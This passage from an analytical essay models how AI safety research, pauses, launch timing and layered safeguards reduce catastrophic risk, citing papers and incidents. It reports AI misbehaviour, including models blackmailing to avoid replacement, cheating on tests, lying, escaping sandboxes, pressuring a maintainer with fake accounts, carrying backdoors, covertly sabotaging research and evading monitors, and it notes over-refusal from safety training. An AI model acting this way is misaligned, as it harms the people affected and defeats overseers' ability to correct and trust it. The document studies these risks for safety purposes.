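In the deadline model, protection in place a day before dangerous AI arrives is as good as protection in place ten years before. When protection accumulates, earlier research is worth more because it lowers the hazard for longer. A month's pause at the start of the scenario, with safety research continuing at its usual rate, adds 0.086 to S. This removes about 0.086 × 1.386 = 0.119 from the cumulative hazard still ahead, while the month of waiting adds only 0.002. The benefit of a pause shrinks as development proceeds, and from about month 16 a pause does more harm than good, because the existing AI model is already dangerous and little hazard is left to prevent.

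In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses the same scenario to ask when a developer should spend computing power on safety if it can take only a limited amount from customers. At full speed, 50% of computing power goes to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Customers can lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth.

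If the developer spreads the extra safety work evenly, safety receives 14.8% of computing power throughout and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57.7%. A better plan starts with more than a third of computing power on safety and returns to 5% by the time F reaches 0.5. This lowers the risk to 51.0% with the same total loss to customers. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach reduces it to about 14%.

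Here, early safety work protects against more of the hazard still to come. It also takes less from customers, because at first they have little computing power to give up and the models they use are weaker. Taking computing power from capability research as well would slow development and give protection more time to build up. In the tests at this budget, doing so lowered the risk by less than one additional percentage point when the developer could vary the split over time.

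Stronger models might make safety research more productive, which would be a reason to wait. But this would reverse the result only if productivity grew by more than 5.5% a month and more than tripled between F = 0 and F = 1. Gan also assumes that customers' services count equally at every date. A society that cared less about extra services as it grew richer might prefer to spend more on safety later.

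### Choosing when to launch

Other models put most of the danger at the launch of superintelligence. The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that the chance of a catastrophic launch declines gradually with safety work. If the risk is p₀ today and safety improves at rate r, a launch after t years has a risk of

p₀ · e^(−rt)

This is the stock of protection again, with S = rt, applied to one event instead of to every month.

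Waiting makes the launch safer but leaves people exposed to other dangers that superintelligence could reduce. Bostrom summarizes a 2021 model by Damon Binder that weighs this background risk of extinction against the one-off risk of launching. The best time to launch is when the chance of success is growing at a percentage rate equal to the background hazard. If that hazard is a constant m and the launch risk falls at a continuous rate r, the launch risk at the best time is m / (m + r). For example, if other dangers have a 0.2% chance of ending humanity each year and safety work cuts the launch risk by 10% a year (r = 0.105), the launch should wait until its risk has fallen to 1.9%.

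Bostrom's own model considers the interests of people alive today, who lose much more by waiting because many of them will die of ordinary causes. It assumes they have an average of 40 years left, which means a 2.5% chance of dying each year. A successful launch would reduce this to one in 1,400, because superintelligence would deliver powerful medical treatments. With the same 10% annual safety progress, the best time to launch is when the risk falls to 18.6%, ten times the figure from the extinction calculation. Both calculations assume the same technology, so the thresholds differ only because of what people lose by waiting. A model that also counted future generations could support a much longer wait.

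The next table applies Bostrom's formula to a launch risk that starts at 50%.

| Annual fall in launch risk | Best waiting time | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

When safety progress is very slow, waiting reduces risk too little to justify the deaths in the meantime. When it is very fast, a short wait is enough. The longest waits come at intermediate rates of progress. Some risk remains at launch in every row, so the model has a best launch date even though it includes no date on which alignment is solved.

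Safety progress probably won't be this steady. Bostrom also considers a version in which progress is moderate until researchers have a system ready to launch, then speeds up in a "safety windfall" as they study that system and use it to help with their research. The fastest gains last weeks or months, and good progress continues for about another year. After that the easier problems run out and progress slows. A short pause just after the system becomes available is therefore worth more than a pause of the same length earlier or later. In many of the cases Bostrom examines, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years.

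People would also learn during the pause how dangerous the system is, so they need a rule for responding to evidence instead of a fixed launch date. In one version of the model, researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another 20%. A system with a 10% risk passes the test nine times in ten, and one with a 20% risk passes eight times in ten. A few tests can therefore expose a terrible system but can hardly tell these two apart. The tests still improve the decision, because people can launch sooner after a series of passes and wait longer after failures.

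Bostrom acknowledges that there may be no single launch, only a series of advances and deployments as AI spreads through the economy, and expects his main reasoning to still apply. But a threshold for one launch would need some adjustment, because ten deployments that each have an independent 2% risk of catastrophe have a combined risk of about 18%. Some of the danger would also continue between deployments, as the state hazard does in Gan's model.

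### Whether old knowledge protects against new models

In their simplest form, all these models assume that safety knowledge keeps its full value as AI improves. The factor e^(−S) reduces the hazard of a model at F = 1 just as much even if researchers learned everything they know at F = 0. Bostrom likewise assumes that years of work on weaker systems can reduce the risk of launching a system whose design is still unknown. He allows for slower progress while researchers lack the real system, but not for the loss of what they have already learned.

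*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* tests this assumption by letting S shrink as capability grows:

dS/dt = new learning − d · (dF/dt) · S

If d is zero, all knowledge keeps its value. If d is 0.69, half of what researchers knew at F = 0 still counts at F = 1. Because S is an exponent, halving it reduces protection by much more than half. An S of 4.05 cuts the hazard 57-fold, but half that S cuts it only about 7.5-fold. At that rate, a developer that did all its safety research at the start would need an S of 8.1 to have 4.05 left at the end. With all computing power on safety, reaching 8.1 would take 34 months, compared with 17 months for 4.05.

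The table gives the paper's results for both cases. The pause in the first two rows moves the computing power used for capability research into safety for 12 months.

| Result | All knowledge carries over | Half carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the chance of catastrophe from a pause at the start | 60 points | 44 points |
| Best time to start the pause | Month 0 | Month 2.1 |
| Lowest productivity at which learning first keeps both promises | 69% | 107% |

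The pause still helps a lot when half the knowledge is lost. The plan to spend a year on safety and then follow the original path does much worse, because it fails even if safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes. If research also becomes three times as productive by the end, the best time to start the pause moves to month 9.2. Starting then lowers the risk by 48 points, compared with 45 for starting immediately.

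Gan's companion paper models 13 ways safety research might work, including some in which knowledge loses value as models get stronger. In the ten versions where safety work does not also speed up capability research, a regulator can choose one fixed division of computing power in advance and keep risk within 0.28 percentage points of what it could achieve from the same options if it knew how safety research works. When safety knowledge transfers poorly to stronger models, the best fixed division therefore hardly changes, but more risk remains.

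These tests cover only gradual loss. With d at 0.69, the stock shrinks by 7% as F goes from 0.9 to 1. A real safeguard might work on several generations of models and then fail on the next, for instance because the new model can detect when people are testing it. If S fell from 4 to 1 in a single training run, the hazard would rise 20-fold.

Developers could look for such losses by applying old safeguards, unchanged, to each new model. A safeguard that cut some kind of failure 20-fold on the old model but only 10-fold on the new one would have kept 77% of its value (ln 10 / ln 20 ≈ 0.77). This test can measure only failures that people can detect, and the catastrophe in these models may begin with one they can't.

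## How partial measures add up across safeguards and domains

The models above put all safety knowledge into one stock, S. In practice, a developer has many separate measures, such as training against deception, monitors that watch an agent at work, and filters for dangerous requests. Their combined effect depends on whether they guard against the same failure or different ones.

### Several safeguards against one failure

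Suppose an AI agent sometimes tries to send confidential files out of a company. A monitor checks each command before it runs, and a filter checks all data leaving the network. Each misses 10% of the attempts. If they fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the attempts get past both. If they miss the same attempts, 10% get through and the filter adds no protection.

Most pairs of safeguards fall somewhere in between. If each misses a share p of the attempts, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that gets past both is

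p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

| Correlation between misses | Attempts that get past both | Share of the monitor's misses that the filter also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the number of successful attempts. A safeguard that misses 10% of attempts adds ln 10, or 2.3, to the stock of protection, and two independent ones add 4.6. With a correlation of 0.5, the pair adds 2.9, so the filter contributes only 0.6. Developers can measure the filter's contribution by testing it on attempts that the monitor has already missed. They can also look for safeguards that each catch what the other tends to miss. The correlation is then negative, and fewer than 1% of attempts succeed.

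Safeguards can fail together even if they have no parts in common, because some attempts to get past them are harder to catch than others. Suppose each safeguard misses 5% of ordinary attempts and 55% of the cleverest tenth, for an overall miss rate of 10%, and that the safeguards fail independently within each group. Then 3.25% of all attempts get past two safeguards. Adding a third safeguard of the same quality lowers this to 1.7%, far above the 0.1% that three fully independent safeguards would allow. An agent that made only clever attempts would get past two safeguards 30% of the time.

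People who study accidents often picture safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, apply this picture to humanity's survival, with four layers:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- People ban research that would make it extremely powerful.
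- Extremely powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- People reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Any one of the four layers is enough. If each had a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others, all four would fail about 6% of the time. At 80% each, they would all fail about 41% of the time.

The paper describes the obstacles facing each layer as structurally independent, but the layers could still fail together. Competition makes it hard for countries to agree on a ban and leaves developers less time for alignment and oversight. Some layers may also work against each other. The paper cites people's plans to control powerful AI systems as one reason to expect those systems to come into conflict with people, so stricter oversight could make alignment harder. Good oversight would also prevent many of the AI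 accidents that supporters of a ban would use to push for one.

Human and AI reviewers may have the same blind spots. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a research programme in which AI agents help to align their successors. Much of this research is hard to judge, and the paper argues that people and agents would overlook the same systematic errors, even if no agent sabotaged anything. Researchers would then wrongly believe that the next system was aligned, whereas if they had found no solution, they would know that they had failed.

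### Risks in different domains

Several safeguards against the same failure protect people as long as one of them works. But when several kinds of catastrophe are possible, one unprotected domain is enough to cause disaster, so the hazards add up across domains.

Suppose AI creates three hazards of 1% a year each, from cyberattacks, engineered diseases and loss of control. New measures cut the hazards from cyberattacks and diseases by 90%. The total falls from 3% to 0.1% + 0.1% + 1%, or 1.2%, a reduction of 60%, and loss of control now makes up 83% of the remaining hazard. Another tenfold improvement against cyberattacks and diseases would bring the total down to 1.02%, while halving the hazard from loss of control would bring it down to 0.7%.

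Averaging S across domains can overstate protection. In this example S is 2.3 in two domains and zero in the third, so its average is 1.53, which would mean a 78% reduction if it applied everywhere. The true reduction is 60%, which corresponds to an S of 0.92. A modeller who uses a single stock of protection therefore needs to calculate the hazard in each domain first and add up the results.

### Uneven progress on failures that people can measure

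Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, applied the same procedure to ten kinds of misbehaviour:

- sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling the truth)
- deception
- hallucination
- concealing uncertainty
- social bias
- privacy violations
- power seeking
- reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success)
- obeying jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training
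- obeying prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads

AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, trying to improve small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier results, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour on a single chip, and get back its scores. The rules forbade copying answers from a stronger model.

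Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark, a method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The evaluator rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. It also kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents.

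The agents made progress on all ten failures, and their top-scoring methods beat the untrained model on every hidden benchmark. These methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers proposed something. The comparison favours the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores and the researchers could not.

But progress varied widely. The best method against deception closed 82% of the gap, while the best against sycophancy closed 26.4%. Part of the difference may come from the models, since Chen and colleagues tested deception on one and sycophancy on another.

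Progress against a failure can also be limited to the benchmark used to measure it. In a separate experiment, the agents worked on a single prompt injection benchmark. Their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but on two other prompt injection benchmarks, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other.

Fixing one failure might make another worse, so Chen and colleagues also had agents work on ten failures at once, using a slightly different list and two larger models. Twelve agents spent a week on each model. For the smaller model, which has 32 billion parameters, the next table compares the best method that passed every check with a higher-scoring one that the evaluator rejected.

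| Failure | Gap closed by best accepted method | Gap closed by rejected method |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 54% | 77% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 43% | 74% |
| Child safety | 38% | 31% |
| Harassment or hate | 33% | 88% |
| Deception | 23% | 49% |
| Sycophancy or delusion | 17% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 14% | 30% |
| Self-harm | 13% | 58% |
| Misinformation | 12% | 18% |
| Help with causing harm | 9% | 43% |

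The rejected method made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Of the 73 methods that failed a check, 69 failed the check for such refusals. The accepted method improved all ten behaviours together, so the main conflict was between safety and helpfulness rather than between different kinds of safety.

These percentages describe scores in simulated conversations, not the chance of harm. If harm fell in proportion to the scores and all ten failures were equally dangerous, the accepted method would reduce total harm by about a quarter. If help with causing harm instead accounted for nine-tenths of the danger, the method would reduce total harm by only 11%.

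The study's precautions against cheating also show the difference between similar and dissimilar safeguards. Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, and another copy of Opus 4.8 checked the code for violations, so the two copies may have had the same blind spots. The agents also had no permission to read the hidden benchmarks, which were stored under a separate user account, so a mistake by the checker would not have exposed them.

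Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had good public tests. Without a test, the agents have no score to improve. Some failures may also appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers can run far fewer experiments on those than on failures they can study in half an hour. Progress is therefore likely to be fastest on the failures that are easiest to measure, which may not be the most dangerous ones.

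Developers also report progress on particular behaviours in their own frontier models. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that in controlled tests Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was less prone to escape from sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running agents. Even a large gain of this kind has a limited effect on the total hazard. If such escapes made up a third of the hazard and became 90% rarer in real use, the total would fall by 30%.

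### One model with two sets of safeguards

Protection can also differ between two versions of one model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

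Fable's safeguards include classifiers, programs that sort requests by risk. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that the classifiers block most biology research and high-risk cybersecurity tasks, such as writing code that exploits a vulnerability. Older models answer these requests instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. For Mythos, more of the protection comes from checking who is asking. Anthropic's business customers can use Mythos 5.2 without joining the cybersecurity programme, but only inside a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether anyone has fixed them.

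The classifiers also block some harmless requests. When the first version launched in June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said the company had tuned them cautiously so it could release the model quickly, and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic describes the new safeguards as equally robust. If so, most of the requests that are no longer blocked were probably harmless, and the same protection now disrupts users less.

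Fable's classifiers reduce the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons, mainly by limiting what people can do with the model. They do much less to improve alignment. If training had left the underlying model with a tendency to deceive its users, Fable and Mythos would both have that tendency, and a classifier that detects dangerous biology would not remove it.

### How the cost of protection grows with the model

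A safeguard that is practical today may not be practical on a much larger model. The evidence on this is mixed. Some studies found that larger models flatter users more, while others found that their stated confidence matches their accuracy better. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) treats these as separate quantities that may grow at different rates.

The paper defines the alignment burden as the amount of some resource, such as training data or computing power, that a method needs to bring a model down to a fixed rate of failure. For a risk r and a model of size N, the burden is

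B_r(N) = a_r · N^(α_r)

The constant a_r sets the level of the burden, and the exponent α_r determines how fast it grows. If the developer's budget grows in proportion to N, the burden takes up a shrinking share of the budget when α_r is below 1, a constant share when it is 1, and a growing share when it is above 1. This is the safety tax again, with a separate curve for each risk. A model ten times as large needs about four times as much safety work if the exponent is 0.6, which cuts the share by 60%, and about fourteen times as much if the exponent is 1.15, which raises the share by 41%.

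When developers do several kinds of correction, the kind with the largest exponent eventually makes up most of the work. Canale gives a toy model in which jailbreaks have an exponent of 0.6, sycophancy 1 and reward hacking 1.15. At first reward hacking accounts for 22% of the correction work. After the model has grown a millionfold it accounts for 84%, and the combined work takes up about twice as large a share of the budget as it did at the start. Measurements on small models would not reveal this. In the toy model they give a combined exponent of 0.91, because the slow-growing risks still make up much of the total. Deception grows fastest, with an exponent of 1.3, but nobody detects it, so it adds nothing to the measured correction work.

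The toy model's numbers are illustrative. To get real ones, Canale ran two preregistered studies, fixing the plan of analysis before anyone saw the results. One used existing data on text classifiers of eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, whose developers had repeatedly attacked them and trained them on the attacks. On the main task, spotting spam, the computing power needed to cut the attackers' success rate to 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters. As a share of the computing power used for the original training, it fell from about 0.3% in the smallest model to 0.03% in the largest. The exponent may be too low because the smaller models went through more rounds of training, against attacks that strengthened more slowly.

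The result depended on which attack the developers used in training. When they trained the classifiers on a weaker attack, no model of any size reached the target against the strong one, so there was no exponent to estimate.

The other study used the same training recipe to correct Qwen2.5 language models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, about a 144-fold difference in size. The table shows how the resources needed for correction, as estimated by the fit, change over that range.

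| Risk | Exponent | Cost for the largest model relative to the smallest | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | 0.8 times | Cost grows more slowly than the model |
| Stated preference for power, wealth or survival | 0.48 | 11 times | Cost grows more slowly than the model |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 83 times | Undetermined |

A risk can become more common without becoming much harder to correct. Before correction, sycophancy, measured as agreement with the user's stated view, rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest. Yet in two extra runs, the largest model needed only 128 to 256 training examples to reach the target, about as many as much smaller models. Including these runs lowers the exponent for sycophancy to 0.83, but the verdict is still undetermined.

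The choice of test also matters. The target for false answers was 10%, and the largest model started at 12%, so it needed little correction. Canale also calculated what it took to halve each model's own starting rate. On a comparable reading of the data, this test raised the exponent from 0.09 to 0.57 and left the verdict undetermined.

A hidden behaviour was much harder to remove. The study planted a backdoor in five models with up to 14 billion parameters, which made each model give a hostile reply whenever a secret trigger appeared in the prompt. When the training examples included the trigger, 128 to 256 of them removed the backdoor at every size. When the examples didn't include the trigger, the backdoor remained after 4,096 of them in four of the five models. The backdoor may have been unusually persistent because it was in a separate component that the safety training could counteract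 but not edit.

Protection against one risk sometimes carried over to another. Training against false answers lowered the rate of risky stated preferences by 16 percentage points, and training against risky preferences lowered the rate of false answers by 14 points. Training against sycophancy hardly affected either rate. Adding up the cost of each correction could therefore overstate the total cost.

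These results are mildly encouraging for visible failures. But the exponents for false answers and risky preferences rise towards 1 among the larger models, so the advantage of size may not last. The study also relied on questions with two possible answers and counted only the training itself, not the work of finding the failures. Canale makes no claim about current frontier models.

### Spending the most on the most dangerous tasks

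Reserving the most expensive safeguards for the most dangerous tasks matters more if developers cannot afford to use them everywhere. If a fraction f of tasks costs m times as much as usual, total cost rises by f × (m − 1), so spending a hundred times as much on one task in a thousand adds only 9.9%. The extra money could pay for closer monitoring while an agent works, or for a model that developers have vetted more thoroughly. Such a small increase answers much of the objection that a company with expensive safeguards would lose its customers to competitors without them.

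Mistakes in sorting tasks can make a selective safeguard much more expensive. Suppose the safeguard makes each flagged task cost a hundred times as much. If the sorter flags only the one dangerous task in a thousand, the total bill rises by 9.9%. If it also flags 1% of the harmless tasks, the number of flagged tasks rises elevenfold and the added cost reaches 109%. If it flagged 5% of all tasks, the total bill would be almost six times as large. Fable avoids this problem because it passes flagged requests to an older model instead of a more expensive one.

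Missed tasks matter more for safety. If the sorter catches 80% of the dangerous tasks, and the expensive safeguards remove 99% of the risk from those, total risk falls by 79%. Improving the safeguards until they remove 99.9% would increase that reduction to 80%, while instead improving the sorter until it catches 95% would increase it to 94%. Like the untouched domain in the earlier example, the tasks the sorter misses soon account for most of the remaining risk.

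A developer could let only its most carefully vetted agents change the code that trains frontier models. Any other agent would have to submit a request to them, however harmless its task appeared, so the developer may not have to judge every task separately. Companies already handle bank accounts this way, giving only a few trusted employees direct access and having everyone else submit requests.

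Concentrated spending therefore suits dangers that depend on a recognizable action or a restricted resource. It is weaker against harm that builds up through ordinary work, such as small flaws an agent adds to thousands of routine programs. An agent that could tell which tasks had expensive safeguards could also save its misbehaviour for the rest. Developers could check for this by applying the full safeguards to a random sample of the tasks the sorter labels harmless. Sampling one in a thousand would add about another 10% to the cost and let them estimate how much danger the sorter misses.

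## Whether partial progress carries over to much stronger systems

A developer can use random checks to measure how well its safeguards work on its current agents, but not whether they would work on far more capable systems. People who work on AI safety disagree sharply about whether they would. Those who take a continuous view expect AI to improve through a long series of similar systems, so that developers can learn from each one how to make the next one safe. Those who take a threshold view expect AI to reach a critical threshold of capability, beyond which nobody could correct a serious alignment failure, and they doubt that lessons learned below it will still hold above it.

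OpenAI has moved from something like the second view to the first. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), it says it used to picture AGI as a sudden moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, the only way to prepare was to practise by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next system safe is to release the current one and study how people use it.

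### The incremental case

The case for relying on this kind of learning needs four premises:

1. Failures appear while people can still correct them.
2. Fixes for one system help with the next.
3. The steps between systems are small.
4. Measured alignment tracks real alignment.

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, has published some of the best evidence for them. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) describes a worrying start to 2025. Developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Some researchers had long feared that this would produce models that pursue their own goals and hide them. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on software tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most of the leading models would blackmail people to avoid being replaced. Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo about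 it.

Later results went against the memo. Between May and November 2025, each new Claude model scored as more aligned than the last, and models from OpenAI and Google improved too. Much of the improvement came from simple measures. To stop Claude from taking harmful actions such as blackmail when it worked as an agent, the team made some example answers, practice scenarios and data for the system that assigns rewards. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards, the measured rate of such actions was essentially zero.

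Leike doesn't extend this result to superintelligence. Researchers are still working "on easy mode", because the models aren't really superhuman and people can understand what they produce. Once people can't understand it, improving alignment would be like raising a score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. Leike calls this the hard problem and says it is unsolved.

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares think the outcome depends on solving the hard problem. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer no. They think people who knew what they were doing could in principle build an AI with some tolerance for error in its goals, and that it could turn out very well. But they think nobody is close to knowing how, and they expect partial alignment to end in catastrophe.

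### Failures that people can still correct

The alignment researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a safety job in December 2025 because current methods seemed likely to be enough. Transformer reports that the main reason was that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure. No single new model is likely to gain a decisive advantage, because models need enormous capital, improve slowly during training, and have so far advanced smoothly.

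A failure in July 2026 fits this description. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people outside the test (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. AISI concluded that the incident caused no real-world harm. It improved its sandboxes and monitoring, and by October both AISI and Anthropic had published investigations.

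Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that people could investigate this failure only because Mythos 5 was too weak to prevent them. In *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), they point out that scientists often accept a wrong theory until new evidence overturns it. For example, most scholars believed the Sun went around the Earth until Galileo saw moons circling Jupiter. With superintelligence, the evidence against a favourite theory of alignment could be an AI that kills everyone, leaving nobody to correct the theory.

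This argument differs from the deadline model, in which a later arrival of dangerous AI always helps. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would probably solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but would very likely settle on a wrong answer even with three hundred years if it could never test its theory on a much smarter AI. More time therefore helps little unless people can use it to run informative tests.

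The threshold also doesn't have to be very high. The AI in the book's fictional catastrophe is not far beyond human ability. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, agrees with Garriga-Alonso that one new model is unlikely to be able to take over the world directly. But developers will probably use that model to design its successor. If it secretly passes its own goals to that successor, a later, stronger model could take over. The decisive failure would happen inside an ordinary research project, perhaps long before anyone noticed any harm.

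Garriga-Alonso replied that developers would have plenty of time to examine a suspect model with the help of the previous one. He expected sabotage to show up in the suspect model's written reasoning or in probes, tools for detecting signs of deception inside a model. Hubinger was less confident because some sabotage takes very little reasoning, such as reversing one sign in the code to spoil an experiment.

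A Lawfare review of the book calls its central thesis unproven because it depends on three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. If early takeover attempts were likely to fail, people could learn from those failures too. They could learn from Hubinger's scenario only if somebody traced the later trouble back to the model that started it.

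### Whether fixes carry over

OpenAI describes lessons from earlier models, or from different training methods, as "useful but not definitive" for future ones. It therefore looks for methods that become more effective as models improve, such as having a model write critiques that help people notice flaws in another model's work.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs weak enough to study safely will unavoidably differ in many critical ways from the first ones powerful enough to be a point of no return. In their view, even a mature science would struggle to deal with every difference in advance. They compare the present state of AI to alchemy, because developers grow their models through training and don't understand the result.

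Suppose there are 10 or 20 such differences, developers must handle all of them, and their chance of handling each one is independent of the others.

| Chance of handling each difference | Chance of handling all 10 | Chance of handling all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |

With 20 differences, raising the chance of handling each one from 70% to 80% increases the overall chance of success by about one percentage point, while raising it from 95% to 99% adds about 46 points. Early progress can therefore look almost worthless even though later progress depends on it. If nobody has thought of one fatal difference, better work on the other 19 barely helps.

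Whether partial progress carries over depends on how many of the differences between weaker and much stronger systems matter. A commenter quoted in *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* accepted that conditions where mistakes are survivable differ from conditions where they are fatal, but replied that the two "might be similar in the relevant respects". A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia despite countless differences between the two places. The commenter said that an argument this abstract cannot show whether alignment methods will carry over as reliably.

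Hubinger names some differences that could matter. People can now check a model's work and correct it, but when a model does things they can't follow, they no longer have a reliable source of right answers to train it on. The misbehaviour seen so far has also been crude. Models have written down their bad intentions and fallen for invented scenarios, but more capable ones may hide their motives better. Developers may also train models on long real-world tasks, such as running a business for profit, which would reward them for gathering resources and influence and for avoiding shutdown. Hubinger thinks current models are quite well aligned and gives none of these problems more than a 50% chance of leading to catastrophe.

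Garriga-Alonso proposes having each aligned model help supervise the next, which will be only slightly smarter. In an experiment with sandwiching, people with limited knowledge of a subject successfully supervised a stronger model with help from AI. Critics replied that this worked because the people and the AI were good at different things, which will no longer be true when AI is better at everything. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods of this kind have worked better than expected, but that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human level.

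Yudkowsky and Soares also object to treating an AI that behaves well 95% of the time as 95% of the way to a good outcome. Two agents could each behave well in 95% of tests for different reasons. The first makes random mistakes in one task out of twenty, and a second check catches most of them. The second agent misbehaves whenever it is sure that nobody can stop it, which is the case in 5% of the tests. Beyond the critical threshold, nobody could ever stop the second agent, so it would misbehave 100% of the time. Developers couldn't distinguish the two agents by test score alone, but they could by looking at which tests each one failed.

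### How large the steps are

Iterative deployment works best when developers release systems often and change little each time. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) that OpenAI may not meet these conditions, because some of its new systems could be very different from earlier ones.

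Whether the gaps between successive models are growing depends partly on how people measure them. Hubinger argued that AI progress is smooth but exponential, so each gap is larger than the last. A commenter who had worked on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, replied that progress on that index had been roughly linear. Such indexes work like chess ratings, where a 100-point lead means the stronger player is expected to score 64% against the weaker one, whether both are beginners or grandmasters.

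Another common measure is the length of task that a model can complete, which has doubled at fairly regular intervals. Going from one hour to two and going from 100 hours to 200 are equal steps on a logarithmic scale, but a person checking the work has one extra hour of it to check in the first case and 100 in the second. For oversight, the number of hours may therefore be more relevant than the number of doublings, at least until AI systems can do the checking reliably.

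Steps can also come faster without becoming larger. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post about a letter from AISI to the British prime minister, reports that the testing organization METR estimates models now improve about twice as fast as before because AI does so much of the research. If developers also released models twice as often, each step would stay the same size, but developers would have half as long to learn from it.

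Yudkowsky and Soares say their argument doesn't depend on fast progress or large steps, because even a small step can cross a threshold. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks problems are especially likely when AI systems become more powerful than humans, because the range of things they can do, including hiding their actions, would expand radically.

Gradual changes can also combine into a sudden one. In a discussion of recent safety trends, a commenter suggested treating scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, as the product of four factors: how strongly a model resists correction, how misaligned its goals are, how well it gets around its guardrails, and how well it understands its own situation. If three factors are at 80% and the fourth is at 1%, scheming occurs about 0.5% of the time. Raising the fourth to 80% increases this to 41%. Researchers would see very little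 scheming until the fourth factor rose, but tracking all four would give them plenty of warning.

Small steps are not in themselves a reason to release systems sooner. In its post, OpenAI attributes its caution over GPT-2, a language model it initially held back in 2019, to its old belief in a sudden leap. Nolan reports that Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, disputed this. Brundage said that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared lessons at each one, as its current philosophy recommends, and that none of this depended on expecting a leap. He worried that the new account would require people who raise concerns to show overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone delayed a release. A developer that worked this way would often release its next system before learning from the last one.

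### Whether measured alignment can be trusted

Leike's best measure of alignment is an automated audit. An AI agent tries to provoke the model into misbehaving in a given scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and a separate AI judges the transcript. Leike calls the method very imperfect, but other tests and users' impressions agreed with its results.

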